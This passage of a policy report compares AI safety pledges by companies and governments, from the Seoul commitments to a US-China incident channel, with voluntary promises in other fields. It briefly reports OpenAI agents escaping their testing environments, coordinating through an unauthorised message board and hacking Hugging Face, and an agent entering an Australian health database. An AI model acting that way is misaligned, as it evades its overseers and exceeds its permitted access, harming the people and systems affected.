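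| Text | Most exact promise or request | Could an outsider show a breach? |
|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima code, 2023 | Test for risks and report publicly on capabilities and limits | Sometimes, mainly if a company publishes nothing |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Publish a framework by February 2025 | Yes |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Don't develop or deploy a model above the company's own risk thresholds | Rarely, without access to internal tests |
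| New Delhi commitments, 2026 | Share findings on how people use AI and test in more languages | Only if a company did almost nothing |
| Dumfries House Principles, 2026 | Keep humans in control of AI | Hardly ever |

This decline in precision doesn't necessarily mean companies have become less willing to make promises. The organisers had different aims, and six companies signed the more specific White House accord in the same autumn as the Dumfries House talks. But coming after the Seoul pledge doesn't in itself make a new set of principles stronger.

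### How parts of the pledge became law

The main achievement of the Seoul commitments may have been getting companies to write documents that lawmakers could then make compulsory. Two laws now require such documents, in different ways.

The European Union's AI Act places legal duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic" risks, meaning risks large enough to affect society as a whole. A code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out how they can meet those duties. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that refuses must still show that it complies with the duties in some other way. The Future of Life Institute lists Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Mistral and OpenAI as signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined to sign.

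The code closely resembles the Seoul text. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that defines "measurable" risk levels, as METR notes. They may develop or release a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, which preserves much of the Seoul promise to stop. The company still makes that judgement, but a regulator can now ask to see its reasoning. Since August 2026 the European Commission has also been able to impose fines. Because the framework goes to the AI Office, Mistral may have written one that the public can't see.

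California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect in January 2026, relies more on publicity. It applies mainly to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train the largest models. Each must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. If a developer materially changes its framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It must also publish a report on each new frontier model by the day it releases the model. Under that rule, Google could not have released Gemini 2.5 Pro three weeks before describing its risks.

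The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation. That is small for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, though a finding that it broke the law could hurt it much more in other lawsuits or with customers. Stelling and colleagues point out that it is still legally unclear what counts as a violation of a company's own framework.

In an early dispute over the California law, the Midas Project accused OpenAI in February 2026 of breaking it by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without safeguards that the company's framework required for models with high hacking ability. OpenAI replied that it had complied, because the framework required those safeguards only for models that could also act on their own for long periods, but it conceded that the wording was ambiguous. California's attorney general can take such a dispute to court, which no one could do under the Seoul pledge,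 but a judge would still have to interpret a vague sentence that OpenAI had written.

California's law also lets a company reduce its legal risk by promising less, because it makes the company keep to its framework but doesn't require the framework to contain a promise to stop. Anthropic dealt with this partly by publishing a separate document for the California law, which left its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary promise that it could loosen two months later. European rules have less of this problem because the code sets minimum contents for the framework.

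It is hard to say how much of this legislation the Seoul pledge caused. EU negotiators had agreed on the main outlines of the AI Act in December 2023, so Europe would have regulated these models anyway. California's legislature had also been working on an earlier AI safety bill before the summit. But both eventually required safety frameworks, which companies had invented and 16 of them had endorsed at Seoul. By 2025 large developers could not easily argue that writing one was impractical, because most had already done it.

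Illinois lawmakers are going further. The Future of Life Institute points to their bill, SB 315, which would require independent audits and so address one of the main gaps in the companies' own frameworks. The institute's reviewers warn that such rules will achieve little if regulators treat them as a formality.

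## Governments' AI declarations from Bletchley to New Delhi

Governments made promises of their own at these summits, but most are too vague to break. The few that an outsider can check are mainly promises to hold another meeting, write a report or create a new institution, and states delivered nearly all of those. They failed at the one harder task they set themselves, agreeing on when a model becomes too dangerous. In the most specific recent promise, the United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold more talks by November.

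### What governments signed

Twenty-eight countries and the European Union endorsed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023, agreeing that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Getting both the United States and China to endorse that statement was an achievement, but it expresses a belief and includes no call to act. The signatories also resolved to support an international research network on AI safety and to develop policies, which could differ with "national circumstances". Their plan to meet again in 2024 was the easiest part to check.

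At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 27 countries and the EU signed a ministerial statement. They pledged to work out shared thresholds for severe risk, such as the point at which a model could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. They hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in Paris. China took part in the summit but didn't sign the statement.

Governments did not agree on shared thresholds in Paris, the clearest case of their not doing what they had said they would. Each company therefore continued to choose its own under the Seoul pledge.

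The Paris summit, in February 2025, gave more attention to access to AI, jobs and energy use. About 60 countries and organisations, including China, signed its statement. Several of the concrete items were things the organisers had already launched, such as a platform to fund AI in the public interest. The signatories also reaffirmed a commitment to start a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI at the UN. That commitment was specific enough for others to tell if it was broken, but UN members had already promised both in September 2024, in an agreement called the Global Digital Compact.

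The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign, apparently for different reasons. The British government complained that the text lacked "enough practical clarity on global governance" and didn't deal properly with national security. The American vice-president, JD Vance, warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry.

The New Delhi Declaration of February 2026 won much broader support. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) reports that 88 countries and international organisations adopted it, including the United States and China. Britain, which had found the Paris text too vague, also endorsed it.

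The New Delhi declaration contains little, if anything, that a signatory could violate. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) reproduces a revised draft from 10 February, shortly before the summit. The draft uses "voluntary" ten times and "take note" six times, but never uses "risk" or "safety". In a typical clause, governments take note of a voluntary platform for sharing successful uses of AI. A government that never looked at the platform would still fully comply. Nolan describes the adopted declaration as broad in its ambitions, which included ethical safeguards and transparency, but thin on operational details.

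| Text | Support | Most testable clause | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Meet again in 2024 | Done |
| Seoul ministerial statement, 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Work on shared risk thresholds before the Paris summit | None agreed |
| Paris statement, 2025 | About 60 countries and organisations | Start a UN scientific panel and dialogue | Done |
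| New Delhi Declaration, 2026 | 88 countries and organisations | None in the draft of 10 February | Nothing to test |

### Why support grew as the content thinned

The obvious explanation is that vague texts, like resolution 242, are easier to agree to. This fits the behaviour of the United States, where the same administration refused the Paris text and endorsed the New Delhi one a year later, though it had not become keener on international rules. In his New Delhi speech, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, rejected centralised oversight of AI and encouraged other countries to build on American technology. He could still endorse the declaration because it set up no oversight.

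But the guest lists also changed. Britain invited a small group of countries to Bletchley to discuss the most dangerous models. France and India held much bigger events, and many of the governments that came were more worried about being left without AI than about losing control of it. Nolan reports that some policymakers saw New Delhi as continuing a shift from governance to commerce that began in Paris. So the later texts contain less about severe risks partly because the hosts and most of the guests wanted to discuss other subjects. The number of signatures would probably have grown less if India had invited only the Bletchley countries.

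Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute said that delegates discussed child safety, national security and loss of control in the corridors "with greater urgency than ever", but that none of it reached the official outcome. His institute campaigns on these issues, so he was unlikely to be satisfied, but the draft supports his claim, since it does not mention risk.

Compliance figures are also useless for comparing the declarations, because the later ones commit governments to less. Every government that endorsed the New Delhi text has probably kept it, while those that signed the Seoul statement missed their own target. The Seoul statement was still more useful, because people could tell when governments had failed to meet it.

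### National safety institutes and their new names

The signatories at Bletchley agreed to improve the public sector's ability to deal with advanced AI, and several of them created AI safety institutes, government bodies that test models and study their risks. Britain and the United States announced theirs around the time of the summit. Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Canada followed in 2024. That November, a network of these institutes held its first meeting in San Francisco, with nine countries and the EU as members.

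The British and American institutes are little evidence that the declaration had an effect, since both governments had decided to create them before or during the summit. The later institutes are better evidence that the summits had an effect. Governments rarely set up a new kind of agency so soon after one another by coincidence, and the meetings gave each a model to copy and a network to join.

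Governments then changed the purpose of some of the institutes. On 14 February 2025, three days after declining to sign in Paris, Britain renamed its body the AI Security Institute. It would focus on serious threats such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. That June, the US Commerce Department turned its institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The centre still tests models for cyber and biological risks, but it also assesses foreign rivals' models and helps protect American companies from foreign regulation that the department considers burdensome. In December 2025, the international network also dropped "safety" from its name, which now refers to measurement, evaluation and science.

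The names are weak evidence of change, since both institutes kept the work closest to governments' concerns at Bletchley, and British testers still examine leading companies' models. The American institute's new mandate matters more, because a body that grew out of an effort at cooperation is now meant to resist other countries' rules. None of this broke the Bletchley Declaration, because governments had promised only to develop "relevant" public capability, and each government decides what is relevant.

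### The science report

The International AI Safety Report is the clearest success of the Bletchley process, though the declaration doesn't promise it. The countries at the summit agreed to it separately and asked the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to lead a review of what researchers know about the risks of advanced AI. About 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD nominated experts to advise him. An interim version came out before the Seoul summit, the first full report in January 2025, before Paris, and the second in February 2026, before New Delhi.

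The governments' compliance had an effect, since the report almost certainly wouldn't exist if they hadn't commissioned it. But complying required very little of them. The report summarises evidence and avoids recommending policies, so a government can help fund it, praise it and then do nothing. Even so, the United States backed the first report but not the second.

### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

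The United States led the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, which the Assembly adopted without a vote in March 2024. The resolution encouraged states to promote "safe, secure and trustworthy" systems. That July, the Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on helping developing countries build their AI capacity, also without a vote. Neither resolution set a deadline for states.

Resolution 79/325, of August 2025, was more practical. It created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, with 40 members serving in a personal capacity, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance for governments and others to discuss the subject. The panel must produce a yearly report that informs policy without prescribing it. Both bodies deal only with non-military uses. *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the Assembly launched the dialogue on 25 September 2025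 and agreed to sponsor sessions in 2026 and 2027.

The Assembly appointed the panel in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and the American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. The United States has no veto in the Assembly, so it could not stop the appointment.

The panel was working by September. NYU Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes a brief in which the panel set out how OpenAI's agents escaped their testing environments in July, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face. The UN had therefore kept its promise to create a panel, which took up a current and embarrassing case within months of its appointment.

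The panel can't do much beyond that. It has no power to inspect companies or see their internal tests, so it depends on what developers and governments disclose. The American objection that it amounts to global control of AI is hard to reconcile with such a limited mandate, though UN bodies sometimes acquire new tasks.

### The great powers in the Security Council

In principle the Council could use its binding powers to regulate AI, but its meetings on the subject suggest that this is very unlikely.

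On 24 September 2025 the UN Security Council held an open debate on AI under South Korea's presidency. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked states to agree a legally binding ban by 2026 on lethal autonomous weapons that operate without human control. He also said that humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons. Yoshua Bengio told the Council that scientists still don't know how to design AI that will reliably follow instructions and avoid harming people. Many delegates wanted international rules, and Panama's foreign minister called for a regulatory framework. Sierra Leone's foreign minister wanted protection from "a few countries and private companies" with immense power over everyone else.

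According to the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*, the American delegate replied, "We totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control". He argued that overregulation concentrates power, stifles innovation and makes it more likely that someone will use AI "for tyranny and conquest". He also listed "so-called 'existential risks'" among the ideological fixations that he said endanger progress. Less than two years earlier, the United States had signed a declaration at Bletchley warning of catastrophic harm from AI. A new president had since taken office, and the declaration did not oblige him to maintain that position.

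The argument about tyranny has some merit. A global regulator would have to include governments that censor their own citizens, and those governments would have a say in what it required. That is a reason to be careful about the regulator's powers, but it doesn't show that countries can manage without any shared rules, such as one on telling each other about a dangerous failure.

AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches in the General Assembly's 2026 debate, compared with five four years earlier. On 23 September France chaired a Council briefing on the most advanced models. The NYU Center on International Cooperation calls it the first Council meeting to focus specifically on safety risks from increasingly capable systems, including loss of human control. France argued that AI was spreading expertise useful for cyber, biological and chemical attacks, which would bring it within the Council's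 responsibilities. The same day, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health statistics database.

Kratsios told the Council that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". This position is slightly softer than the previous year's because it accepts dialogue, but it still rules out global governance, and the United States has a veto.

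China took the opposite side. In the 2025 debate, its vice-minister, Ma Zhaoxu, urged states to reach a consensus on global AI governance. Five days after the 2026 briefing, a foreign ministry spokesman said China wanted the UN to be the main channel for AI governance, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

China risks little by taking this position while the United States blocks the outcome. It can call for UN rules without saying which ones it would accept for its own companies and army. It stayed out of the Seoul statement on risk thresholds, so its record on more detailed texts is mixed at best. Chinese officials could answer that Western governments organised that process, whereas every country takes part from the start in the UN. That is a fair reason to prefer the UN, but it doesn't show whether China would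 sign anything strict there.

### Military AI and who refused to sign

The civilian declarations gained supporters as they became vaguer. The Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on the responsible use of AI by armed forces, where support fell when the hosts asked for more.

| Summit | Support | Notable refusals |
|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 countries, including the United States and China | Israel |
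| Seoul, September 2024 | About 60, including the United States | China |
| A Coruña, Spain, February 2026 | 35 of the 85 countries present | The United States and China |

Governments at the first summit, in The Hague, issued a general call to use military AI responsibly. The hosts had not invited Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine. The later A Coruña text set out 20 principles, covering human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessments and testing. It was still non-binding, and countries would share information about their oversight only where this was consistent with national security. Even so, the two leading AI powers did not endorse it.

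The extra detail probably put some governments off, but it can't be the only reason. The United States had changed presidents since the Seoul meeting, and its relations with European allies were poor in early 2026. A government opposed to international AI rules in general might have refused a shorter text too, although the new US administration endorsed the New Delhi Declaration later that month.

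The United States had also promoted a declaration of its own since 2023, which more than 50 states endorsed, though Russia and China did not. The declaration includes some fairly practical measures, such as legal reviews of military AI and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The first version also had a clause on keeping humans in control of decisions about nuclear weapons, but the version other states endorsed left it out.

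In November 2024, President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed in Peru that humans, not AI, would decide whether to use nuclear weapons. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* notes that this was the first such agreement between the two countries and that it followed months of Chinese reluctance to discuss nuclear arms at all. The text was short and the commitment serious. But Biden's administration had adopted the rule for itself a month earlier, and neither country can inspect the other's nuclear command systems, so either might break the agreement without the other ever knowing.

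By the American account, President Donald Trump and Xi reached a broader understanding when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports how the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described it to CNBC the next day. He first said that humans should be involved "in any military decisions" that AI makes, and later in the interview that no "major military operation" should start without a human involved.

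These are very different promises. An autonomous drone that picks and strikes a single target would break the first, but might not break the second if a general had approved the wider attack. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi speaks more generally of ensuring that AI "always remains under human control". Unless the two governments publish a common text, each can later say it agreed to whichever version suits it.

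### The US–China incident channel

US and Chinese officials held an AI dialogue in Geneva in May 2024, but no second round followed under Biden. Earlier in 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Until then, little cooperation had followed the 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons, according to The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance Beijing*.

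Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that the first exchange took place in September 2026, during trade talks in the United States. Xi then made a state visit to Washington. On 25 and 26 September the two governments announced that they had set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and would create a communication channel for AI incidents. The visit brought no major breakthroughs, but Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that some experts valued these steps because working groups might stop problems from escalating. The two countries also planned a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces.

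The official versions of even this short announcement differed. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The White House said the next exchange would happen "by November 2026", while the Chinese government said "in November 2026". The American text also refers to "super intelligence" where the Chinese text refers to AI. Both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to the White House statement cited in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

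The bigger gap is that neither government has defined an incident. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information in mid-November on who would staff the channel, what would count as reportable or what either country should do after an alert. Bessent said the aim was for each government to quickly warn the other of a serious incident involving its own models. Without agreed criteria, a government that keeps quiet about an incident can say it wasn't serious. A warning could also backfire. Christopher LaRoche, cited by EconoTimes, argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without a common understanding of how to respond, one country might mistake a technical failure for an attack.

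Chinese commentators saw the same gap. People close to the Chinese negotiators told 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, that time had been very short in September and that the two countries had left the specific problems for November. The account's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* lists what the next round should settle: what counts as a major risk, which incidents to report, how quickly to report them, what information to share and what happens if a government doesn't report. The last item is the most ambitious. Neither government has publicly accepted any penalty for failing to report, and it's difficult to imagine one that the United States and China would both accept.

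Each government also has reasons to stay silent. A government that sent an honest alert would reveal to a rival what its models can do and where its security failed. Bessent has called Chinese models "dangerous" and said attackers are using them, and the United States tightened its restrictions on advanced chips for China in the week of the Shenzhen meeting. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, suggested starting with limited, non-sensitive technical information. That seems sensible, because a channel that handles small matters reliably is more likely to work in a crisis than an unused one.

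The channel has some force that the summit declarations lack because it is reciprocal. If one government hides an incident and the other finds out, the other can stop sharing its own warnings. But finding out can take months. OpenAI's model entered the Australian system in June 2026, and Australia's prime minister did not disclose it until late September. A channel between Washington and Beijing would not have helped Australia anyway.

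Gilad Abiri argued in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that reporting incidents helps only after something has gone wrong, so the American and Chinese governments should next discuss what a developer must do before releasing a powerful system. Bessent said pre-release checks were on the American agenda for November. But Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The two American positions are compatible only if the checks stay voluntary or each country sets its own.

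It is unclear whether the November round took place. On 10 November Bessent said the two countries would advance the dialogue in Shenzhen and share testing methods, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later the governments had not announced a separate date. Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met, and either government could describe that as the promised exchange, but a conversation between leaders is a poor substitute for officials working through what counts as an incident. On 24 November, five days after the leaders met, Caixin still described the next dialogue as set for that month.

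A delay of a few weeks would be a minor breach. Holding the talks on time but leaving "incident" undefined would matter much more, because the channel would then exist without obliging either government to use it. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

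## Voluntary promises in other fields

Researchers have studied in detail whether three kinds of voluntary promise were kept: G7 and G20 summit commitments, the chemical industry's safety programme and agreements to reduce pollution. As with AI declarations, the parties chose what to promise and no court could make them deliver. Governments do much of what they promise at summits, but many of those promises require little. American chemical companies that joined their industry's programme cut pollution no faster than companies that stayed out. The most encouraging case is the North Sea, where governments did more to reduce pollution under a non-binding declaration than they had under a binding treaty.

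### How researchers score summit promises

The European Union takes part in G7 summits alongside the seven countries, and the G20 adds others, including China, India and Brazil. Each summit usually produces more than a hundred promises. Research groups at the University of Toronto select some of the most important and score each member's compliance with each: 1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for doing nothing or the opposite of what was promised. They then convert the averages into percentages, so a score of 0 becomes 50%.

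The latest G7 assessment, *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026), checked 20 of the 148 promises from the 2025 summit in Canada. Average compliance was 80%, down from 92% and 96% for the previous two summits. The European Union scored 95%, Canada 93%, the United States and France 73%, and Japan 65%.

Members fully complied in 106 of the 160 individual scores, or 66%. They partly complied in another 45 and failed in nine. The overall figure is 80% because each case of partial compliance counts as half.

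The G20 does somewhat worse. *2024 G20 Rio de Janeiro Summit Final Compliance Report* (Wu and Kaur, 2025) scored 13 of 174 promises and found average compliance of 70%. Brazil, which hosted the summit, and the European Union scored 92%. The United States scored 27%, the lowest of any member, down from 94% on the promises from the previous summit. President Joe Biden attended the Rio summit in November 2024, but Donald Trump was president for most of the monitoring period, and the Biden government's promises were a poor guide to what the Trump government would do.

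G20 compliance scores also vary by subject. *G20@20 Review's Recommendations and G20 Compliance* (Kirton, 2026) puts the average since 2008 at 81% for macroeconomic policy and 60% for crime and corruption.

### Are the promises too easy?

Critics of these scores can point to the wording of the promises, some of which a government can hardly fail to keep. These are five of the twenty promises from the 2025 G7 summit.

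| Promise | Average score |
|---|---|
| Take actions that support biodiversity and restore nature | 100% |
| Enhance border management and enforcement | 100% |
| Sustain investment in programmes that help small businesses adopt AI | 88% |
| Support countries facing debt challenges | 56% |
| Develop a roadmap for a critical minerals market, with minimum criteria | 31% |

Almost any conservation programme would satisfy the first promise. The roadmap was much more specific, and no member fully complied. Wording explains only part of the difference. The promise on debt is also vague but still scored badly, probably because helping debtors can be expensive.

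The way the researchers choose promises may also raise the average. The Global Governance Program's *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (2026) tells them to choose promises first for importance and balance, but also to consider whether members can make progress within a year and whether reliable information is available. A promise to continue an existing policy can qualify. Other rules lower scores. For example, a member gets −1 if the researchers search thoroughly and find no evidence that it acted.

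John Kirton, who directs the G20 scoring, judged 70% of the 195 promises made at the 2025 Johannesburg summit to be weak and unambitious. He wrote that leaders largely promised to carry on as before (Kirton, 2025, *The Substantial Performance of the G20’s 2025 Johannesburg Summit*).

Some evidence points the other way. Kokotsis reports in *G7 France* that compliance was 86% for ambitious, strongly worded G7 promises on energy and 81% for weakly worded ones. If easy promises were inflating the average, one would expect higher compliance with the weakly worded ones. But the manual classifies wording mainly by its verbs. It counts "will support" as strong and "support" as weak, although neither requires a government to provide any particular amount of support. The comparison therefore shows that firm language doesn't reduce compliance, but not that governments keep difficult promises.

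The G7 Research Group found that members' compliance with G7 promises on AI has averaged 92% since 2018, compared with 78% for promises on all subjects. Both AI promises it scored from the 2025 summit were about adopting the technology, in small businesses and in energy systems. Most governments want that anyway, so the high score is weak evidence that they would keep a promise to restrain their own developers.

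None of these scores measures whether a promise changed what a government did. The manual's standard for compliance includes new or altered effort after the summit, but a government that fulfils a promise by chance can also count as complying. Rapson and Kirton (2024) looked for ways summit hosts could raise compliance. The most plausible were holding a ministerial meeting on the same subject that year and using more binding language. They also concluded that external factors largely determine performance, which limits how much the summit text can affect it.

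*Can You Trust G-7 Promises?*, an older study by von Furstenberg and Daniels, applied a stricter test to 209 measurable economic promises from the summits of 1975 to 1989. It divided the change each country achieved by the change it had promised. A country growing at 3% that promised 5% would score 0.5 if it reached 4%, and −0.5 if growth fell to 2%. The average score was 0.317, so the countries achieved about a third of the change they had promised. They did better on energy, at 0.67, and worse on inflation, at 0.22.

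Kirton and Cormier (2015) restate that result as 66% on the Toronto scale. This conversion makes compliance look high, because a country where nothing changed would score 50%.

Von Furstenberg and Daniels rejected the idea that leaders mainly made safe promises. Over 40% of the promises were to reduce inflation within a year, which a government can easily fail to do. They argued that leaders made such promises because politicians gain from looking active, even when they are likely to fall short. Their findings conflict with the Toronto results less than they seem to, because leaders in the earlier study promised outcomes they only partly controlled, while the Toronto groups mostly score what governments did. The average score was too far above zero to be chance, but the two economists declined to say whether the summits had changed policy or the leaders had just forecast changes that were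 already coming.

### Responsible Care

The chemical industry offers a better test of whether promises change behaviour, because some companies made the promise and others didn't. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% by 1990. The industry's main American trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme that every member company had to join.

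The programme's six codes contained more than 100 management practices but no limits on emissions. Each company chose its own targets, as frontier developers do under the Seoul pledge. The pollution code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but set no amount. King and Lenox pointed out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that a company could meet that requirement by using less paper in its offices. Companies assessed themselves every year. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a company for falling short.

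In a study published in 2000, King and Lenox examined 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. They used the emissions that plants must report to the US government, weighted by toxicity. Because larger plants pollute more and some products are dirtier to make, they estimated the expected emissions for a plant of a given size and type, and measured how far each plant was above or below that. Then they compared how quickly members and non-members improved.

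The companies that joined tended to be dirtier than others in the same sector. In the simpler statistical models, members then improved more slowly than non-members. In a model that allowed for lasting differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant. King and Lenox were therefore cautious about saying that membership made companies worse, but more confident that it hadn't made them improve faster.

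Looking only at members would have made the programme look much more effective. The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so the association could truthfully point to large reductions after it launched the programme. But non-members were improving too, and their improvement sped up after 1990 while members continued at about their old pace. King and Lenox suggested that the programme may have helped indirectly by drawing attention to the companies outside it. According to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Lenox attributed the industry's progress mainly to public pressure and greater efficiency.

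This is fairly strong evidence, but companies chose whether to join. If those with the hardest pollution problems were keenest to join, the comparison would make the programme look less effective than it was. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to correct for this in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, using data on 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001. For each plant, they used the circumstances of the company's other plants to predict whether the company would join. If local rules force a company to clean up a plant in New Jersey, for example, joining becomes cheaper for the whole company, but those rules shouldn't directly change what its Louisiana plant emits. If the Louisiana plant also gets cleaner, the programme is a more likely cause.

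The two economists found no reduction on average. In several versions of the analysis, members' plants had 7% to 9% more toxic air pollution per employee than they would have had outside the programme, enough to cancel about a year of the industry's normal progress. The method assumes that companies don't copy cleaner technology from one plant to another. The economists tested that assumption, but statistical tests can't fully settle it.

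Responsible Care seems to have worked better against accidents. In *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), Finger and Gamper-Rabindran used a similar approach and found that membership reduced the likelihood of an accident by about two-thirds. Companies had their own reasons to take the safety codes seriously, because an explosion can wreck a company's own plant and make headlines, whereas slightly higher emissions may go unnoticed.

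The association began to require outside certification after 2002. Terry Yosie, who defended the programme that year, told the Duke Chronicle that a "modernized management system" had replaced the old codes and that a new security programme included third-party verification. Both pollution studies end before these changes, so they can't show whether certification helped. The requirement was a sensible response to the criticism, but certifiers of a management system mostly check that a company has the right procedures, so a plant could pass without reducing its emissions.

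King and Lenox thought self-regulation probably needs informed outsiders who can impose penalties. They contrasted Responsible Care with the body that American nuclear operators set up to inspect one another's plants. That body could turn to the government's nuclear regulator, and twice gave it inspection findings on a plant. In one of those cases the regulator ordered a shutdown. The nuclear industry also had fewer companies and less competition, so enforcement may not be the only reason its programme did better.

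Their research depended on a law that made every large plant report its emissions, whether or not its owner had joined. No comparable law exists for AI, and the audit of the White House pledges had no comparison group of non-signatories.

### The North Sea

Promises without penalties can still change what governments do, according to David Victor, Kal Raustiala and Eugene Skolnikoff, who edited the case studies in *The Implementation and Effectiveness of International Environmental Commitments* (1998). They concluded that governments usually complied with binding environmental treaties, but often because they had agreed only to what they already knew they could do. Governments were sometimes willing to promise more in a non-binding text, and sometimes changed more as a result.

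The North Sea was one of the main examples. Since the 1970s a binding treaty had covered pollution from land but produced few common limits. Britain in particular resisted uniform limits on discharges, and preferred to judge pollution by the quality of the water that received it. In 1987 ministers from the countries around the sea met in London and issued a non-binding declaration. They promised to cut the dangerous substances that rivers carried into the sea by about half between 1985 and 1995. They promised the same cut in nutrients entering vulnerable areas, where they feed harmful algae. They also set dates for ending the dumping of harmful industrial waste and the burning of waste at sea.

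By 1995 most of the countries had roughly halved their phosphorus pollution and their discharges of many of the dangerous substances, but they missed the target for nitrogen by a wide margin. This was largely because much of the nitrogen comes from farming, and governments were reluctant to confront farmers.

Some of this would have happened without the declaration. Several countries were already removing phosphates from detergents and improving sewage treatment. In 1988 a huge algal bloom and a virus that killed thousands of seals made the public much more worried about the North Sea. Britain is the best evidence that the declaration had an effect, because it had been the most reluctant of the main countries. In 1990 it agreed to stop dumping sewage sludge at sea by the end of 1998, and it met that deadline. Britain made this commitment before a European law set the same deadline in 1991,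 though after that the promise was no longer purely voluntary.

Air pollution agreements show the same trade-off between ambition and compliance. In 1988 European and North American governments signed a binding protocol that mostly required them to freeze emissions of nitrogen oxides. Twelve European countries also signed a non-binding declaration promising cuts of about 30% by 1998. Most of the twelve missed that target. But if the declaration led a country to cut emissions by 15% instead of only freezing them, it still reduced pollution more than the protocol required. It is hard to tell whether the declaration caused any extra cuts, because the countries that signed it were already the keenest to act.

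von Furstenberg (2008), in *Performance Measurement under Rational International Overpromising Regimes*, makes a similar case for ambitious promises. He argues that governments routinely promise somewhat more than anyone expects them to deliver, and that this is predictable and, up to a point, productive. The difficulty is knowing where that point lies, because a government that misses every target will eventually stop being believed.

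The North Sea declaration had advantages that many voluntary promises lack. Ministers negotiated it themselves, and because missing the goal would not break the law, they could accept an ambitious one before they knew exactly how to meet it. The group was small, and several of its members badly wanted cleaner water. The main targets had a percentage, a starting year and a deadline. Ministers met again in 1990 and 1995, with reports comparing what each country had done. Victor, Raustiala and Skolnikoff particularly emphasized this kind of regular review, which let governments see who was falling behind and revise measures that weren't working.

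Non-binding texts don't always do better than binding ones. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, a binding treaty that restricted trade with countries outside it, eliminated nearly all production of the main chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Even in the North Sea, binding European rules were later a large part of why governments built sewage plants and controlled farm pollution. The declaration probably helped mainly by getting governments to agree on the goal earlier than they would have agreed to a law.

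## What the cases have in common and where they differ

In the UN cases, the best predictor of whether a government complied is whether anyone who could punish it for refusing wanted to. AI pledges have part of the same problem, because the governments that could penalise the leading developers also want them to succeed. But companies chose their pledges, most pledges involve much smaller concessions than giving up territory, and more people can put pressure on a company than on a permanent member of the Security Council. Ignored resolutions are therefore only weak evidence that AI pledges will fail.

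### The cases compared

The columns below follow the four questions from the first section: agreement, exactness, checking and cost.

| Addressee and demand | Agreed to it? | Exact? | Who checked? | Who could impose a cost, and did they want to? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq: leave Kuwait | No | Yes | Anyone could see | A coalition could and did | Driven out in seven months |
| South Africa: leave Namibia | No | Yes | Anyone could see | Three permanent members mostly refused | Independence after about 20 years |
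| Israel: stop settlements | No | Yes | UN reports | The United States could but would not | Ignored |
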